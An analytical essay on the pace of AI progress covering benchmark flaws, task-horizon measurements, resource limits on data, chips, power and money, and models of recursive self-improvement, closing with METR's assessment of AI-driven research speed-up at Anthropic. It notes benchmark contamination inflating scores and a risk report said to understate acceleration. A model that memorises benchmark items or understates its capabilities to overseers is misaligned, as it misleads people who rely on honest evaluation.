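Faulty benchmarks can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. It reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. Scores on such a benchmark will level off even if models keep improving. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores.

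Newer scores on older tests also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, roughly three times the best score of October 2025, but the model could use tools, which may account for part of the difference.

### Reliability and real work

A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs. METR also reports an 80% horizon, and according to tdo's post, GPT-5's is 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If an AI had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as in Ord's model, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. An AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have a 99% horizon of only about 14 minutes.

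So the headline figures exaggerate what people can safely hand over to an agent. They don't create the trend, however, because the 80% horizon has grown too. It was about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. (METR revised its tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison with GPT-5 is approximate.)

Naam argues that benchmarks no longer reflect real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their staff use agents, he estimates that the agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

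Part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring time. METR times people with general skills in the field, and an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. That could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Real requests are also often vague or impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but he had to estimate by how much.

The choice of 80% also affects how fast the agents seem to be improving. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents therefore succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. This means the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time at least doubled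 in seven months, which is slower than some forecasts but not a plateau.

OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures exaggerate the gains if researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, but understate them if researchers now assign harder jobs of the same length. Success also varied greatly by type of work, with agents completing 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

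In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of the best models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. A high index score therefore shouldn't be read as the ability to do a job. But a pass-or-fail result doesn't measure progress below the passing standard, and a model can get much better at a job every year without meeting it.

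The Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, shows progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while the other models in its comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3%.

METR has also tested whether better models help the people who work with them. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, from June, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. The pilot was small and used a single task whose result is easy to measure, so it probably shows newer models at their best. Still, it is direct evidence that four months of progress on benchmarks helped people in practice.

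Evidence from the wider economy is much weaker. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads hadn't risen to match, according to MIT Sloan. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Finished output can therefore grow slowly while models improve quickly, so it is a poor measure of their progress.

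### How the forecasts have done

The claim that progress had hit a general wall was wrong. The best ECI score rose by about five points in the six months before July 2025, when Brookings saw no sign of exponential improvement, and by another 15 in the following year. Its commentary also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Agents have since completed nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks. This doesn't strictly refute Brookings, which was describing the agents of 2025, but its conclusion that there was plenty of time to make advanced AI safe now looks complacent.

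The narrower claim about Orion has held up well. Larger pre-training runs alone were bringing smaller gains than people had hoped, and OpenAI's change of strategy suggests it thought so too. Outsiders can no longer test the effect of pre-training separately, because the leading companies now combine it with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

The AAAI survey is too vague to score because it had no date and respondents could disagree about what counts as general intelligence. It is also unclear whether reasoning models count as "scaling up current AI approaches" or as the new idea that the sceptics said was missing. LeCun and Jacob Browning argued in 2023 that a system trained "on language alone" would never approximate human intelligence. Today's leading models also learn from images and from trying things out with tools, so their success or failure wouldn't show whether that argument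 was right.

People who expected very fast progress have also made mistakes. One commenter on tdo's post noted that *AI 2027* had implied 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025, when the best model scored about 75%. Another said that the scenario's curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would match it in time. None did, but Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later. Naam calculates that the original scenario overestimates by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks that agents can do.

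LeCun's bet that language models of the current type will disappear by mid-2028 is still open. Ord's November 2025 forecast that reinforcement learning would produce perhaps one or two more affordable jumps in capability is also unresolved. Since that forecast, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points, roughly the distance from GPT-4o to o1. That rise could be the first of Ord's jumps, in which case a slowdown might begin to show in 2027. If the score keeps rising at the same rate through 2028, either Ord will have been wrong about reinforcement learning or developers will have found another method to replace it, as they did in 2024.

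## Limits on data, chips, electricity and money

Developers have kept making AI more capable partly by using more data, chips, electricity and money. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, a pace that cannot continue forever. How soon it slows depends on how much of each resource is left and whether developers can replace whatever runs short.

### Data

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, later updated with 2024 figures), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much text is on the public web. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages averaging 7,000 bytes of text each, and assumed about four bytes per token. Their median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, but the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

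Much of that text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues think developers can use only 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse. But a model can learn from the same page more than once, and they estimate that a sensible amount of repetition has the same effect as having three to five times as much text. The two adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

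The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, developers would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. Villalobos and colleagues therefore give 2028 as the median date for using up the public text, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date doesn't depend much on the size of the web, because ten times as much usable text would last only about two and a half years longer.

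If public text runs short, developers can buy private text, or train on images and video, which Villalobos and colleagues count as equivalent to another 1,650 trillion tokens before filtering. They can also repeat text more often, although the model learns less from each repetition. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text and adding computer code made up for losing as much as 75% of the original text.

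Another substitute is synthetic data, which models produce themselves. A model can't easily learn new facts from its own writing, but it can learn from work that something else has checked. For example, a developer could have a model write a thousand proofs, discard the 900 that a checking program rejects, and train the model on the rest. Reinforcement learning similarly uses the model's own attempts as training material. Developers then need good tasks and reliable ways to score them. Work that needs judgement is hard to score, so a shortage of tasks could hold back some abilities long after the shortage of text has stopped mattering for others.

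### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, examined whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. A run would then use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each possible limit would allow.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, compared with GPT-4's |
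|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Electricity across a network of US sites | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 times |
| Data, including images, video and audio | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays within the run | 150,000 to 5 million times |

(The last limit exists because some steps of training have to happen one after another, and adding more chips doesn't shorten them.)

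Epoch concluded that the 10,000-fold run was probably possible, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips. To estimate the electricity, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which had needed 27 megawatts to train. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, simpler arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to take three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1. That is roughly 6 gigawatts, compared with about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity in the United States.

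Construction has kept up well with that forecast. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic had about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026, more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. In 2024, Epoch had expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so New Carlisle reached the low end of that range four years early. The largest site Epoch now tracks, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A 6-gigawatt run would still need two or three sites of that size working together, and companies rarely combine sites this way today.

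The record for computing capacity at a single site grows unevenly. From August 2024 it doubled every seven months, but in June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that no site would be much bigger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Epoch expected several giant sites to return the record to its trend soon afterwards, so a lull in 2027 wouldn't show that the industry had hit a limit.

Getting electricity to a site can take years, so land that already has a large grid connection and permits is valuable. Some companies plan to avoid the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own power supplies. Epoch's 2024 study estimated that new gas or solar plants would take three to five years and that power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips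 it supplied. A company already paying for the chips could probably afford that.

Bigger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, but that one to two years is more typical and sites ten times as powerful usually take several years. So companies have to commit far more money long before they know whether the next generation of models will be worth it.

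Chips may now be at least as big a problem as electricity. AI chips need fast memory next to the processor, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts memory at 63% of the cost of their components, up from 52% in early 2024. Three companies supply most of the memory, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). A memory shortage has spread to ordinary computers. Alderson's *Is the AI compute crunch here?* shows the price of one common type of memory rising from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and he expects little relief until new factories open in 2028.

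TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that customers were still asking for more. The hourly price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The increase shows that demand had outgrown supply, but not whether chips or powered buildings are scarcer.

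So far the shortages have slowed growth without stopping it. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had 15% to 20% of the total at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and keep growing fourfold a year while the world's total grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the world's total.

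### Money

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts investment by the biggest data-centre owners at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. It shows that analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then almost no growth until 2030. But these forecasts have been unreliable. According to The Next Web (2026), analysts raised their forecast for 2026 from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July.

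Revenue is much smaller. Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026. For OpenAI, The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in September. Even with the higher figure, the two companies together earn less than a fifth of what the data-centre owners invest. This comparison makes AI's finances look worse than they are, because the data centres last for years and also serve search engines, advertising and other customers.

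However, the companies that own the data centres are running out of spare cash. Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while cash from their businesses was growing about 23%. On those trends, investment would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had only $1.2 billion left after investment in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier. All five are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life. But to keep increasing investment at this rate, they will have to spend savings, borrow or sell shares.

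Lenders have been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the computers alone. Broadcom, which helps make the computers, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. The other $4.5 billion has no such protection and carries 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected debt.

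Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right. But the supplier backing the debt also profits from the computers, and both it and the lenders are counting on AI revenue to keep growing. If it grew less than they expect, they could all lose confidence at once.

A simple example shows how quickly the sums grow. Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today and its compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so $1 buys 1.3 times as much compute as it did the year before. The cost of the largest run after three years is:

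$1 billion × (5 / 1.3)³ ≈ $57 billion

The run uses 125 times as much compute, but the price of compute has fallen by only a little more than half. If the price halved every year instead, the run would cost about $16 billion. To keep the cost at $1 billion, the price would have to fall by 80% every year.

At the rates in the example, a developer that spends a fixed share of its revenue on training needs revenue to grow about 3.8-fold a year. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, slowing to sevenfold. But revenue can't support that rate of scaling for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow dramatically faster. If AI developers together start with $100 billion a year in revenue, 3.8-fold annual growth would take them to about $5.7 trillion after three years, or roughly 5% of current world output, and to more than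 twice current world output after six.

### What it costs to do a task

Running models also takes money and chips, but the price of running them at a fixed level of ability is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten a year. The fall was almost 32-fold for the best-performing models and about 1.7-fold for the weakest. The data for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, were too limited to establish that the price had fallen at all.

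This is close to the estimate Epoch AI gave in its reply to Ord, who thinks the cost of running models will be a lasting burden. In one of Epoch's examples, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of roughly fivefold a year.

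The newest models can still be very expensive on hard tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested agents on long computing jobs and estimated the cost from public prices. Including failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra cost $838 for each task it solved, while Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 cost $19. Most of Astra's cost came from failures, which averaged $664 each, compared with $101 for each success. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which tested agents that analyse data, put Astra at $8.46 per task and a GLM model at about five cents.

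Paying for more tokens doesn't always help. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming agents' token use varied greatly, even between attempts at the same problem, and that the attempts using the most tokens weren't more successful.

Ord worries in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's charts may exaggerate how useful AI agents are. The charts show agents doing longer and longer tasks but leave out the cost, and an agent may be able to do a ten-hour job only by using far more compute for each hour of human work it replaces.

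Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains why a rising bill for AI agents doesn't prove that they are getting more expensive relative to people. Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour job for $5. If a new agent does a ten-hour job for $50, the bill is ten times as large, but the agent still costs 5% as much as the person. If the ten-hour job costs $500 instead, the agent costs half as much as the person, and further increases like that would make it more expensive than hiring someone.

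Redwood Research checked which of these was happening and reached the opposite conclusion from Ord. It found that successive leading models hadn't become more expensive relative to people on the longest tasks the models could complete with a 50% success rate. Even when it limited the models to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task they could complete doubled about every three months.

That is a strong answer to Ord's claim about the past, at least for METR's mostly technical tasks. It doesn't show that agents are cheap on every job, and whether Astra's $838 was a good price depends on what a person would have charged. Epoch is probably right that the cost of any particular ability won't stay high. But falling prices haven't reduced total spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that usage is growing faster than prices are falling, so developers need more chips each year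 to serve customers, and those chips aren't available for training.

### A hard stop or slower growth

Public text is the closest thing to a hard limit, because money can't increase the amount people have already written. But it limits only pre-training, and developers have moved much of their effort to reinforcement learning. Probably, pre-training will improve more slowly, and data shortages will be worst in subjects where nobody can score a model's work cheaply.

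The evidence suggests that limits on electricity and chips will slow AI's growth, though neither is likely to stop it alone. A company that can't get enough of either this year can usually get more in a few years by paying for new power plants or waiting for new memory factories. Either limit can stretch the wait for a bigger model from one year to three.

Money is the least predictable of these limits. The arithmetic makes a slowdown very likely around the end of the decade or sooner, but investors can also change their minds within a week. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that current trends will continue until 2030, but names investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

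Even then, progress wouldn't have to stop. If investment levels off at around $1.1 trillion a year, as Vanguard's figures suggest, companies will still buy new equipment every year, and the chips will keep improving. But if chips improve by only 30% a year, the compute that companies can buy each year will take almost nine years to grow tenfold, compared with 20 months if it grew fourfold a year. Most of the progress in those nine years would have to come from better methods.

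## Whether AI that does AI research can overcome diminishing returns

Research into better methods has so far meant hiring more people and giving them more computers. The idea behind recursive self-improvement is that if AI systems could do the research instead, the supply of researchers would grow every time the systems became better or cheaper to run.

### Good's argument and the objection to it

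I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on the fact that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at all intellectual work would therefore be better than any person at improving on itself. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

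But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, raised this problem in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that discoveries already give scientists better tools for making more discoveries, yet science advances at a roughly steady pace, even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. Thorstad makes a similar objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* and adds that a claim as extraordinary as Good's needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

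The best-known evidence for the objection is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

Diminishing returns in chip research may not undermine Good's argument. Keeping up the pace took 18 times as many researchers, but the transistor count grew about a millionfold over the same period. If the number of researchers had grown in proportion to the transistor count, there would have been far more than enough. The number of human researchers doesn't grow that way, but the number of AI researchers might, because a more efficient model lets the same computers run more copies.

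### When progress speeds itself up

Economists describe the race between research effort and harder ideas with a formula:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a developer gets from a unit of compute, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

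Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, those chips can do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = A^(λ−β)

This rate rises as A grows if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the AI researchers multiply, and progress slows.

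When β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

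Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the formula predicts infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, which is impossible, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point. The formula doesn't show how much progress would happen before then.

The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but automation could cause a very large, sudden burst of progress even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and a company replaces its staff with AI that does 100 times as much research. Progress immediately becomes 100^0.7, or about 25, times as fast. It then slows with each doubling, but if the formula held, it would take more than 15 doublings to fall back to the old pace.

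### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from periods when people did the research. If research effort grows steadily, the formula predicts that efficiency will eventually grow r times as fast as effort. For example, if effort doubles every year and efficiency grows 2.3-fold every year, r is about 1.2. The transistor figures imply an r of nearly 5, while Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy imply an r of about one third.

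Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Their best-documented case was Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers develop in public, which had an r of about 0.8. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on this work in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They gave more weight to estimates for AI itself, some of which were above 1, and thought AI research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Davidson's later work used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

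That range includes both progress that soon peters out and progress that accelerates explosively. Even the central estimate may be too high, because AI companies were buying more computers for experiments while they were hiring researchers. If the extra computers caused some of the progress, adding researchers alone would achieve less than the historical figures suggest.

### Whether compute would hold research back

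People who do AI research test most of their ideas by training models, which requires chips. A company could run a million AIs as researchers and still be limited by the number of chips it has for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace compute. A standard formula for research output is:

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If C and L both start at 1 and ρ is 0.5, the two are good substitutes, and a 100-fold increase in labour raises research output about 30-fold. If ρ is −1, research requires both, so the same increase doesn't quite double output, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

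Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were substitutes. Their second model accounted for the growing size of leading AI systems, which means the same chips can run fewer full-scale experiments. In that model, labour and compute were complements, which would make a software-only explosion much harder. It's hard to be confident in either result, because they conflict and the data cover only four companies.

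Davidson thinks compute would be a weaker constraint than the second model suggests. AI systems doing research could run more experiments on small models, choose them more carefully, and catch bugs before they waste a long run. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. These are good reasons to expect research effort to substitute for some compute, but an idea that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and only a large-scale test can show whether it does.

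People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets compute shortages aside and looks at how AI labour replaces human labour. It distinguishes between making AI cheaper at tasks it can already do and enabling it to do tasks that only people could do before. Suppose 10% of a project's time goes to work that only people can do. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast. Cheaper AI wouldn't change that limit, but AI that could do half of that human work would raise it to twenty times.

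### What developers measure

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

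None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implied. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day writing code and the other half deciding what to write and interpreting the results. If every piece of code still needed the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill the whole day. An eightfold rise suggests that the other work limits output less strictly than this. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

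That assumption is doubtful, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion. One reader who discussed Kwa's note suggested a simpler possibility, that a team can use easily produced code to test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Anthropic itself said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Asking staff how much AI speeds them up isn't much better. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers were doing on their own projects. The programmers were 19% less productive with AI but thought it had made them 20% more productive. Those tools are long out of date, but people may be just as bad at judging their own speed today. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of evidence in its February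 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and they interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

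Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

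The interval makes the result look more certain than it is because, according to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the true figure is 1.1, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. The range reflects the old problem that nobody knows how much a point on the index is worth.

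Much of the case depends on models the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and METR knows them only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety report for its Haiku 5.5 model had earlier estimated a speed-up of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. These models also make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview.

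METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup didn't come from increasing its training compute faster than before, which rules out one of the simpler explanations. In May, Todd had written in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute might explain the apparent acceleration, though he thought it was too early to tell whether the acceleration was real.

METR guesses that about 80% of the present acceleration comes from using AI in research. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and AI raised it from there to 1.9 times. This would mean the company's research is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The staff's own estimates were far higher, averaging a 12-fold increase in productivity from the best internal model in informal Slack polls.

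METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and because individuals can work faster without the company speeding up as much. For example, a researcher can set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait a week for the result. The interviews are more informative. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, although there are signs that it will soon do more on its own.

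METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, including shortages of data, new algorithmic ideas, and compute for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but says that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. If the conclusion is right, the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's models doesn't describe Anthropic's near future.

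The estimate may be too high or too low. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or language model can grade. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later improvement look like acceleration. But AI is still taking over more research tasks, so a figure for the past year could understate the current pace.

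Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The finding is more credible because it went against these expectations, but it is still a judgement about a single company.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can examine the reasoning behind the 1.9 figure reasonably well, but they mostly have to trust METR on the 80% guess and the absence of obstacles. METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

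The difference between what Anthropic knew and what it published had already mattered in August, when its public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but also that the company had plausibly exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's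 early-warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, agreed with much of the assessment but thought the size of the speed-up was hard to determine. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the post in which he explained his view. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

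A British parliamentary committee asked for the complete report. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland office, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR but wouldn't provide the missing material. She also mentioned Dario Amodei's new proposal for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the details, but said Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

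Byrne has the stronger argument. Publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the danger worse, so Anthropic has a serious reason to keep them from competitors. That reason applies much less to a committee that has agreed to keep them confidential. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out, so it had financial reasons to care about how its progress looked.

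### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A company can work twice as fast because of AI and still be nowhere near an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why by modeling AI progress as a set of feedback loops, each made up of several links. One link might be the effect of better models on research output, and another the effect of extra research output on the models. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links.

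In a made-up example, models that are 10% better raise research output by 5%, and 5% more research output makes the models another 5% better. The strength of this loop is 0.5, since each round produces half as much improvement as the last. The original 10% leads to another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so the feedback doubles the total improvement to about 20% before dying out. If the strength rose to 0.75, the total would be about 40%. At 1 or above, the improvements would never shrink from one round to the next, and progress would continue on its own.

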